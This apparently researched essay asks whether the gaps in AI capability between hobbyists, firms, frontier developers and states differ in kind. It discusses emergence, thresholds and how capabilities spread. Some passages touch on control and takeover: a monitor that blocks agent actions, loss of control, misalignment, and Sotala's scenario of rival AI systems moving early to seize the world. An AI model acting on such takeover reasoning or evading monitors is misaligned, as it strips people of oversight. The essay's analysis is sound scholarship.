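# Does AI power differ in kind or only in degree across developers?

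## The question, the actors and the terms

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) is very uneven. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and many more firms, universities and government offices pay to use them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a weaker model and run it at home. States buy these systems, write rules for them and sometimes give orders to the companies that make them. Researchers on AI risk and on international politics disagree about whether this inequality only makes familiar dangers and rivalries larger or smaller, or whether a wide enough gap changes what the dangers are and how the parties can deal with one another.

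Two recent cases give an idea of the range. According to The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the company PrismML had by then compressed a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) into 3.9 gigabytes, small enough for a phone. The newsletter is presumably repeating the company's claim, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, a small group that downloads a model of that size can run it without a data centre or anyone's permission. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, works on another scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

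States are also actors. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the time, the US military was using Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal adds that there is little question that the Communist Party commands China's technology firms.

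The question is partly about risks and partly about strategic relations. The first part is whether the better-equipped actor can cause types of harm that the other cannot, or only more of the same harm. The second is whether the two sides can still bargain with, refuse and deter each other as before. The answers may differ. Suppose a gang with a downloaded model and a company with a far better one can both produce working ransomware. The type of risk is the same in both cases, but a government whose hospitals run on the company's model may no longer be able to refuse the company's demands, even though no new weapon has appeared. A difference in kind could be an option that one side cannot reach with any amount of effort, a relation in which the weaker side can no longer defend itself, or a lead that helps the leader extend it.

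A capability gap is the difference between what two actors can do with the AI available to them at a given time. A lag is the time a follower needs to match the level a leader has reached. The gap can be large even when the lag is short if the leader is advancing quickly.

### Actors

Individuals and small groups have modest funds and no data centre. They include hobbyists, research teams, criminal gangs and terrorist cells. Secondary companies build on other firms' models, or train models of their own that fall well short of the best. Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. States can legislate, tax and use force, whatever AI they have.

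The ranking of the most powerful actors varies from case to case. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal thinks the large firms could cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over, say, taxation. The same firms may have to give way to a stronger state. States also differ hugely from one another. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had the remaining 10 percent.

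The lower boundary may also blur. In one scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), as The Decoder summarises it, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Headcount would then be a poor guide to who counts as small. This is a projection by a company that sells the technology, and Anthropic reports a constraint on such gains in its own work, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

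OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts the developers whose models offer the best performance available at some price, and finds that their number rose from two to eight over three years. The eight include large technology firms and specialised newcomers, from the United States and China, and a given developer tends to keep its place for only a few months. The total number of language model developers grew faster, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. These numbers suggest real competition, but they do not show that eight companies could train the most capable model. A developer can be among the eight because it sells a cheap model of middling quality, if nobody sells that quality for less. The count also relies on the prices of models sold as an online service, so it presumably misses models that developers keep for internal use.

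### Routes to capability

Training a model is the most expensive route. It takes specialised chips, data, electricity and people who are hard to hire, and the OECD lists most of these as barriers to entry. As a rough guide to scale, the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, though that covers all their infrastructure. In return, the trainer decides what the model may do and has it before anyone else. A state that commands a developer can get both benefits without training a model itself.

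An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Downloading such a model costs much less than training one. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can retrain a model to comply with requests it used to refuse. But users get only what a developer chose to release, and their hardware limits how much of it they can run.

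Renting means sending requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The customer may get a better model this way, but on the provider's terms. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a strictly limited set of users, as deeplearning.ai's newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes. It then released Claude Mythos 5, which can break into software that people had believed secure, and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that restricts what users can do. Two companies with the same budget could therefore have very different tools if Anthropic had admitted only one of them. The OECD worries that such selective access gives the chosen firms an undue competitive advantage. It also warns that countries without much AI capacity of their own are exposed to price rises, service interruptions and export controls.

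Theft is the remaining route. A thief who copies the weights escapes the provider's controls, but gets only the model as it stood at the time, and still needs computers to run it and skilled staff to improve it. Know-how leaks more easily. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that hundreds of thousands of technologists work on AI, mostly in private firms, and that nobody can keep secrets at that scale. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks.) Their argument seems strong for ideas that people carry from one employer to the next, but it is weaker for a file of weights on a guarded server.

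### What AI power consists of

A good model does not by itself make its owner powerful. In *AGI is not a milestone* Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify the environment. They apply the distinction to AI systems, but it works for the people who own them too. An actor's AI power has four components:

- model quality: which tasks the model can complete, and how reliably;
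- inference compute: the computation spent on running a trained model, which limits how many copies work and for how long;
- integration with money, data and force: whether the actor can turn the model's output into purchases, products, decisions or military action;
- freedom from someone else's controls: whether a provider, a regulator or a government can refuse, watch or stop the use.

In a hypothetical case, four people and a company download the same open-weight model on the same day, so model quality is equal. The four have hardware for 10 copies and the company has hardware for 10,000. Finding a security hole in a widely used program takes 20,000 hours of one copy's work. If the work divides cleanly among copies, the company finishes in two hours and the four people finish in 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. (Work that divides less cleanly would narrow the difference.) If the program's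 makers fix the hole within those twelve weeks, the four people end up with nothing. In that case, a difference in quantity determines whether the attack can happen at all. If the company then switches to a better model that it rents, it gains quality but loses freedom, because the provider can refuse its requests or close its account, which nobody can do to the four people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of the United States and China shows the same thing with real actors. In May 2025, they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind in models. They thought China was much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which a country needs before it can use AI across its economy. On their account, the American advantage lay in integration and hardly at all in model quality.

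*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for tracking who gains power from AI, says that common mistakes in measuring power include combining its components into a single score and reducing it to resources such as money. The paper draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined power as a relation: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. An actor can therefore be strong towards one party and weak towards another. For example, Anthropic can shut out a customer but can itself be blacklisted by the Pentagon.

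### Types of risk

Misuse is deliberate harm by a person or organisation using AI. An accident is unintended harm from a faulty system or a careless deployment. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Concentration of power means one or a few actors gain so much power that the rest of society cannot hold them in check.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the risks differently, into accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, which can cause an accident or loss of control. An arms race is a relation between rivals, so it belongs to the strategic half of the question.

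Each type of risk depends on different components of power. For misuse, freedom from controls may matter more than having the best model, so a weak model on a private machine can worry people more than a strong one behind a provider's filters. Loss of control depends more on how many agents are running and what they have permission to do. Mint reports that Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through an automatic monitor, which in August 2026 blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. A block doesn't prove that an action was dangerous, but a group running ten agents does not face the problem at that volume, and it probably has no such monitor.

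Concerns about concentration of power are mostly about the leading developers. Segal writes that if frontier developers achieve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields, they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic's warnings include authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns tailored to their targets, neither of which requires superintelligence.

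### Degree or kind: the two positions

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the view that AI power differs only in degree across developers. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any capability threshold will bring sudden effects. They argue that economies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, and that no lead is likely to last because models and know-how spread quickly between countries. They also think that people can choose how much authority to give an AI system, however capable it becomes. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are similarly sceptical of writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve existing institutions.

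Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a moment after which everything changes, but their argument does not rule out an imbalance between two actors. AI could transform the world slowly while one actor stays far enough ahead of another to dictate terms. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, makes the related argument that gradual effects at first do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor do concede that some discontinuities might follow if AI could speed up AI research without limit, and they want early warning systems for this. There has since been movement in that direction. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though it was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

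The philosopher Nick Bostrom is near the other end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares humanity's position under a machine superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The comparison is between machines and people, but in the fifth chapter he applies it to rival developers, arguing that one project might pull so far ahead of the rest that it could achieve its goals on a global scale. Bostrom calls a lead sufficient for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. In a review of the book, Brundage found that it hardly settles the issue and cited the economist Robin Hanson's objection that innovation usually comes from many places at once. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a conditional view in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. He agreed that very fast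 changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

More recent versions of the "kind" position rest on much the same condition. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, thinks that developers may soon build a system able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". Segal sees a future in which middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union never catch up, if frontier models continue to need enormous resources and also begin to improve themselves rapidly. Neither prediction is easy to test as it stands. The policy researcher Helen Toner sensibly asks anyone who expects such a phase change to say which milestone will trigger it and why. She suggests fully automated AI research as one possible milestone.

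## When a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

The idea that enough of a quantity makes a new quality is much older than computing. Hegel's example was water, which cools steadily and then turns to ice all at once. Friedrich Engels made the idea into a general law in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) and included a military example from Napoleon, who compared disciplined French cavalry who rode badly with Mamelukes who rode superbly but lacked discipline. According to Napoleon, two Mamelukes could beat three Frenchmen, but a thousand Frenchmen always beat fifteen hundred Mamelukes, even though nobody rode any better in the larger battle. But Engels's law gives no way to tell which quantities will produce a new quality and which will simply keep growing.

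*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) gives a more careful version from physics. It argues that psychology is not applied biology, nor biology applied chemistry, even though the same physical laws hold throughout. Anderson's explanation is broken symmetry. The laws that govern atoms treat every point in space alike, but the atoms of a crystal sit at particular points, so the crystal lacks a symmetry that the laws have. The change from the symmetric state to the crystal is mathematically sharp in an infinitely large system. Real crystals are finite, so a perfectly sharp change is an idealisation, though a very good one. The paper ends with a dialogue in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money. The disagreement about AI developers is similar, although the exchange itself may not have happened. The blog post *Money and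 more is different* (2020) quotes a Financial Times article that calls it apocryphal.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes the "different" in Anderson's "More Is Different" to mean that new variables and rules now describe the system well. On this reading, a change of kind can be gradual. An engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without following each molecule, and this would hold however slowly the molecules had come together. By the same reasoning, a gap between two developers could open over ten years and still end as a difference in kind.

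Epidemics show the same pattern outside physics. In Scientific American's *How a Landmark Physics Paper from the 1970s Uncannily Describes the COVID-19 Pandemic*, cases double every three days. On Monday the writer worries about a late parcel, by Friday about children sent home from school, and the week after about buying food without a pay cheque. The doubling rate stays the same, but the cases run into limits that do not grow with them, such as the number of hospital beds. The part of the argument that probably carries over best to AI is that a growing quantity changes the situation when it crosses a limit set by something else. For example, if a software maker needs twelve weeks to repair a program, that repair time is such a limit for anyone trying to attack it.

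### The problem of the heap

Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. After enough removals only one grain is left, which is not a heap, although no single removal made the difference. A sceptic could similarly argue that because no single extra chip or week of training turns an ordinary lead in AI into a difference in kind, there is no such difference.

The argument must go wrong somewhere, because it would also show that there are no heaps and that nobody is bald or old. Philosophers disagree about where. Some think there is a sharp boundary that nobody can know, and others think borderline cases have no right answer. Both camps accept that the extremes differ. So there may be no useful answer to whether two AI developers a few weeks apart differ in kind, but there may be one for a hobbyist and a frontier developer.

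People who have to act on a vague distinction draw lines anyway. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how the British nuclear industry does it. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and the wide band between them is left to judgement. The European Union's AI Act uses a single line, at 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. That line serves only as a first filter for closer scrutiny and isn't meant to mark a change in a model's nature. We therefore can't infer a difference in kind from a sharp legal line, or rule one out because the boundary is blurred.

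### Three marks

Sharpness is a poor test of a difference in kind. Three other criteria seem useful, and a gap between developers may meet any one of them without meeting the others.

The first mark of a difference in kind is **new options**, which means that one actor can achieve a result that the other cannot achieve with any amount of time, money or staff available to it. A task that would take a small group 300 years, for example, is not an option for that group. An actor can normally make up for a difference of degree. If its tools are half as fast, it can work twice as long or hire twice as many people. When no such effort within its reach would be enough, saying that the other side has "more" power leaves out the important fact that only one side can get the result.

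The second is a **changed relation**, in which the weaker side loses the ability to refuse, retaliate or defend itself. Robert Dahl makes this more exact in "The Concept of Power" (1957), which treats power as a relation and measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it anyway. If a company has a 10 percent chance of dropping a product unprompted and a 90 percent chance of dropping it on a government's order, the government's power in that matter is 80 percentage points.

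Bargaining depends on both the government's influence over the company and the company's influence over the government. The same calculation measures both, so although it is a measure of degree, it doesn't necessarily support the sceptic. If the company can still change what the government does, for instance by threatening to leave the country, the government has a reason to offer it something. Once the company's influence falls to roughly zero, that reason disappears, even if the government's own influence has barely changed. Influence can also differ greatly from what a count of resources would suggest. A state with far fewer weapons than its rival can still influence it as long as it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first attack.

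AI could also change the relationship between a head of state and their subordinates. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence officers and senior officials, any of whom could refuse an order or stage a coup. Loyal AI systems that replaced these people would remove that check.

The third mark is a **self-reinforcing gap**, a lead that grows through its own effects unless something outside stops it. A follower that faces an ordinary lead can reasonably wait, because the leader may stumble or the know-how may leak. If the lead is self-reinforcing, waiting makes the follower's position worse, so it has to act early or accept the result. Stead and Hobbs include this in their definition of an extreme risk, which requires a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

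Each mark can occur alone:

- New options: the United States landed people on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet Union built a rocket for the same purpose, and all four of its test launches failed. Moscow's ability to refuse American demands or to retaliate was unaffected, and the American lead did not feed on itself. The programme simply ended.
- A changed relation: a hospital rents an AI system to plan its operations and dismisses the staff who used to do it. The system does nothing that those people could not do, and its maker has no growing lead over anyone. But the hospital would need a year to rehire, so it can no longer refuse a price rise. Stead and Hobbs list this kind of thing as technological dependency.
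- A self-reinforcing gap: a translation service with more users collects more corrections, which improve the service and attract more users. Its rivals can still translate the same texts, a little worse, and its customers can leave whenever they like.

The translation service also shows that the third mark, self-reinforcement, is the weakest on its own. Compound interest reinforces itself too, and nobody thinks a large savings account differs in kind from a small one. A self-reinforcing gap matters mainly because it may eventually produce one of the other marks. Stead and Hobbs note that a gap can also open instantly, if someone hacks or seizes an existing system. Such a gap could change a relation without any feedback.

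### A smooth cause with a step-like effect

New options can arise without a leap in technology, as ordinary arithmetic shows. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step does not affect the next. If each step has reliability *p*, the chance of finishing the task is *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Reliability per step | Average failed steps out of 20 | Chance that all 20 succeed | Length of task finished half the time |
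|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% | about 693 steps |

Over the whole task, going from 90 to 99 percent reliability on each step turns an actor who nearly always fails into one who usually succeeds, even though the improvement looks modest on a single step. The last column matters more for comparing developers, because it shows that the better actor can attempt tasks ten times as long. At 69 steps, the actor with 90 percent reliability would succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

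However, the example assumes one attempt and no repairs. If the weaker actor can start again freely, ten attempts at the 20-step task give it a 73 percent chance of at least one success. Checking each step helps even more. An actor who notices each failed step and can redo it once raises its reliability per step from 90 to 99 percent, because both tries fail only one time in a hundred. It then finishes the task 82 percent of the time with the same model. So the step-like effect also depends on how many attempts the actor gets and whether it can see what went wrong, which are conditions outside the model. Some tasks allow neither retries nor time to diagnose a failure, such as a burglary in which a mistake sets off an alarm.

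The step may also be temporary. A success rate cannot go above 100 percent, so if both actors keep improving, the weaker one eventually finishes this task nearly every time too.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a version of this example since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) took its general idea of emergence from Anderson and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near random guessing as models grew and then rose sharply. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected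 the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance on that test at 540 billion parameters with no major change of architecture, so scale had apparently been enough.

If that pattern were general, a developer who could afford the larger model would have had options that other developers lacked and that no one could have predicted from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), blamed the scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right, just as the 20-step example required every step to be right. The researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in each of GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. By that measure, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. They also gave the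 models many more problems and found that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

Long answers cannot explain every case, because many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions. Those jumps came from a metric that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities instead, the jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a Google model. These two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The team also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified a whole set of images correctly. They did not rule out that some abilities emerge abruptly.

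One reply is that success outside the tests is sometimes all-or-nothing too. A thief who gets past nineteen of twenty locks steals nothing, even if his error count has fallen smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that scoring without partial credit could hide gradual progress, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people care about.

The reply seems right, but it covers fewer cases than one might expect. A fraud gang whose messages fool 12 percent of their targets still collects roughly 12 percent of the money, and a programmer can run code, read the error message and try again. All-or-nothing scoring fits best where an actor has few attempts, cannot inspect its failures, or alerts an opponent by failing. Even there, Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful, because if the underlying error rate falls smoothly, a careful observer can estimate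 when the threshold will come. A new option can therefore be both real and predictable, which leaves rivals and regulators some time to prepare.

Later studies have not settled whether smoother metrics remove all the jumps. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports the sceptics. Across nineteen models, scores stayed near zero and then rose suddenly, but a simple regression on the weaker models predicted the stronger ones' performance at every step except the last. The paper attributes the pattern to errors accumulating across steps. By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point, even under continuous scoring, when a model's average error in predicting text falls below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds several continuous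 measures changing abruptly at the same moment, though only in small models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps by showing that a jump in one model's ability can be real even though the probability of that jump changes smoothly with size. The researchers trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting conditions, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to do this and those that had not, with few in between. The two groups remained visible under a continuous measure of error, but the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. The researchers saw the same split when they reset part of an existing model with half a billion parameters 80 times and retrained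 it. In a version three times larger, every run learned the answer format.

If this also holds for frontier models, one of two developers with equal budgets could get a jump in capability by luck, and the other might get it by training again. Nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale, presumably because hundreds of full training runs would cost too much.

Krakauer and colleagues think most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In their view, a jump on a benchmark, however sharp, counts as emergence only if the network has also reorganised internally in a way that permits a simpler description. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the argument has moved from the mathematical form of the metric towards what counts as mastering a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

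Whether models improve smoothly or abruptly matters less for gaps between developers than the length of the dispute suggests. These experiments all compare models, but developers also differ in their computers, staff, money and opponents. Smooth improvement in models can still give their owners a new option, as the 20-step task shows, while an abrupt jump may not if a rival can rent the same model the next day.

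### More than one threshold

There is more than one threshold to watch. Bostrom's is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a lower one, a major strategic advantage, which an actor has once its technology and other assets are strong enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. He defines catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An actor that started a war of that size and was destroyed in it would have met Sotala's threshold but fallen far short of Bostrom's.

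Sotala is writing about AI systems that turn against people, but his reasoning also applies to people who use AI. He observes that an AI would not have to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous. It would need only certain crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. According to the abstract of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter behind the post, such capabilities could appear at any point between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. A developer could therefore pass the threshold in one field years before it does in another, or never pass it in the second.

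The threshold for posing a major risk also depends on how good the world's defences are, as in Sotala's example of biological attack. Better vaccines would raise the threshold, so an attacker who had passed it could fall below it again without losing any skill. An actor's existing assets matter too. Whoever controls a nuclear arsenal can already cause a catastrophe with ordinary human intelligence, so AI adds little to that option, although it may add a good deal for a group that has no weapons.

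An actor's goals affect how capable it must be before it would act. In one of Sotala's cases, two AI systems could each take over the world with enough preparation, but each fears the other will move first. Either may then act early with a poor chance of success, because waiting would make its chances worse. Rival companies or states might reason the same way. If so, the dangerous level of capability could be well below the level needed to win, and it would fall further as the rivals grew more afraid of each other.

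Dahl treats power as a relation between actors, so the threshold also depends on whom the developer faces. An advantage that leaves a city government unable to refuse a developer's demands may hardly affect a large state. Asking whether a frontier developer differs in kind from a small company therefore makes little sense without specifying the result, the opponent and the date.

It takes measurement and history, rather than conceptual argument, to tell whether any real gap has one of the marks. Applying the 20-step calculation to an actual cyberattack, for example, would require knowing the number of steps, how reliable each side is at them, and how many failures a defender is likely to overlook. Evidence of a changed relation would have to include what the weaker party can still do when it refuses, and evidence of a self-reinforcing gap would have to come from how the lead itself grows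 over time.

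## Models of how capabilities spread from leaders to followers

The first developer to pass a capability threshold can do something the others cannot, though perhaps only for a few years. How long this lasts depends on how fast the cost of reaching the same level falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They adapted it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether large AI firms would lose their advantage if models could learn from less data.

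### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations *b* the money buys, and the available algorithms determine the performance *p* of a model trained with that many operations:

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) and *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), so *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

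Performance here means a direct measurement, such as accuracy on a test set. A capability is something a model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem, once its performance is good enough.

Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance each year.

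The paper's cost figures are dated, but they show how strong the access effect has been. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

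Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors: a large compute investor, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a fixed level. At first nobody can afford a model that reaches that level. The large investor gets there first, then the secondary company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has capabilities that neither of the others can reach.

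Suppose, for illustration, that the leader spends $100 million on a training run, the company $1 million and the individual $10,000, and that these budgets never change. Suppose also that a dollar buys four times as much effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) every year. A hundredfold improvement then takes about 3.3 years, so the company gets Capability X 3.3 years after the leader, and the individual gets it after 6.6 years. By then, the leader can train with 10,000 times the effective compute that Capability X required. The lags are the same for every later capability because the ratios between the budgets don't change.

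### What changes the lag

Leaders have increased their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If the leader's spending grows and the follower's doesn't, each new capability takes longer to reach the follower than the one before.

Performance ceilings, by contrast, narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, it stops benefiting from cheaper computing, while the followers keep catching up. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a leader with a thousand times the budget can hardly improve on that. The ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice control that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands and so gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

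But a system's value can keep rising as its score approaches the ceiling. Tucker and colleagues give reliability as an example. As in the 20-step case, going from 99 to 99.9 percent lets a system work about ten times as long before its first error. They add that the same improvement is worth more to a firm with more customers. Better access could even increase concentration for a time, if it lifts only a few firms over the level at which a product such as a self-driving car becomes usable.

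In a zero-sum contest, a very small advantage can be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. In such fields, a follower who halves the gap with the leader may still lose nearly every time.

The model assumes that everyone benefits equally from technical progress, so secret algorithms would slow followers more than the model implies. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much this secrecy matters. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.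 They then split the differences into the effects of training compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. From early 2023 to late 2024, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which is small compared with the roughly 5,000-fold growth in the compute of the top models.

Secret techniques seem to matter more below the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models used compute at least 41 times more efficiently than the least efficient tenth. The results suggest that a follower can become very good at building models that need little compute without getting any closer to the leaders. However, these findings come mainly from one benchmark.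 Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out the compute used for lengthy reasoning before an answer.

A developer can remove the lag altogether by releasing a model's weights. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid to train the model got it at once. The lag for open-weight models therefore depends on a company's decision as well as on costs. Pilz and colleagues also note that specialised tools can be an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders reach dangerous capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

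### Whether the gap closes in the long run

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors keep their advantage unless they meet a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one that spends $1,000 on every training run, measuring each model's loss, or average error in predicting text. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so the larger budget eventually buys almost no extra improvement and the two developers converge.

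All three returned to the problem a year later with two colleagues. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the result depends on how one measures capability. Let *P*(*C*) be performance as a function of effective compute *C*, and suppose that it changes smoothly and never falls as *C* rises. Both developers start at *C*<sub>0</sub>. The follower's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*. The metric is "meek" if the gap

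*P*(*b<sup>t</sup>C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*a<sup>t</sup>C*<sub>0</sub>)

tends to zero as the years *t* go by, for every choice of starting point and growth factors with *b* > *a* > 1. Otherwise the metric is "mighty". On a mighty metric the gap may grow without limit, but it may also settle at a constant size.

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek. Neither developer's score ever falls or passes the bound, so both approach the same highest value and the difference between them disappears. Any test scored from 0 to 100 percent is therefore meek.

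A metric *P*(*C*) without an upper bound is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that *P*(*C*)/log log *C* tends to zero. The theorem assumes that the slope of *P*, plotted against log log *C*, eventually only rises or only falls. The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. After many years, the ratio of the logarithms of the two developers' compute settles at log *b* to log *a*, so the difference between their values of log log *C* settles at a constant.

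Few familiar measures grow that slowly. Going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>50</sup> operations adds only 0.69 to log log *C* (with natural logarithms). In practice, then, the important question is usually whether what one cares about has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows only as a power of time, although convergence takes longer.

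### A worked illustration

As an illustration, suppose a fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 4-fold a year because of cheaper chips and shared progress in algorithms. A frontier developer also triples its spending every year, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. These rates are rounded from those in the appendix of Fogelson and colleagues. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.154</sup>, where *C* is effective compute and the exponent is close to the one Gundlach and colleagues use. If both developers start with a reducible loss of 1, the gap between their losses after *t* years is 4<sup>−0.154*t*</sup> − 12<sup>−0.154*t*</sup>.

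| Year | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap in loss | Gap in log<sub>10</sub> of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.682 | 0.126 | 0.48 |
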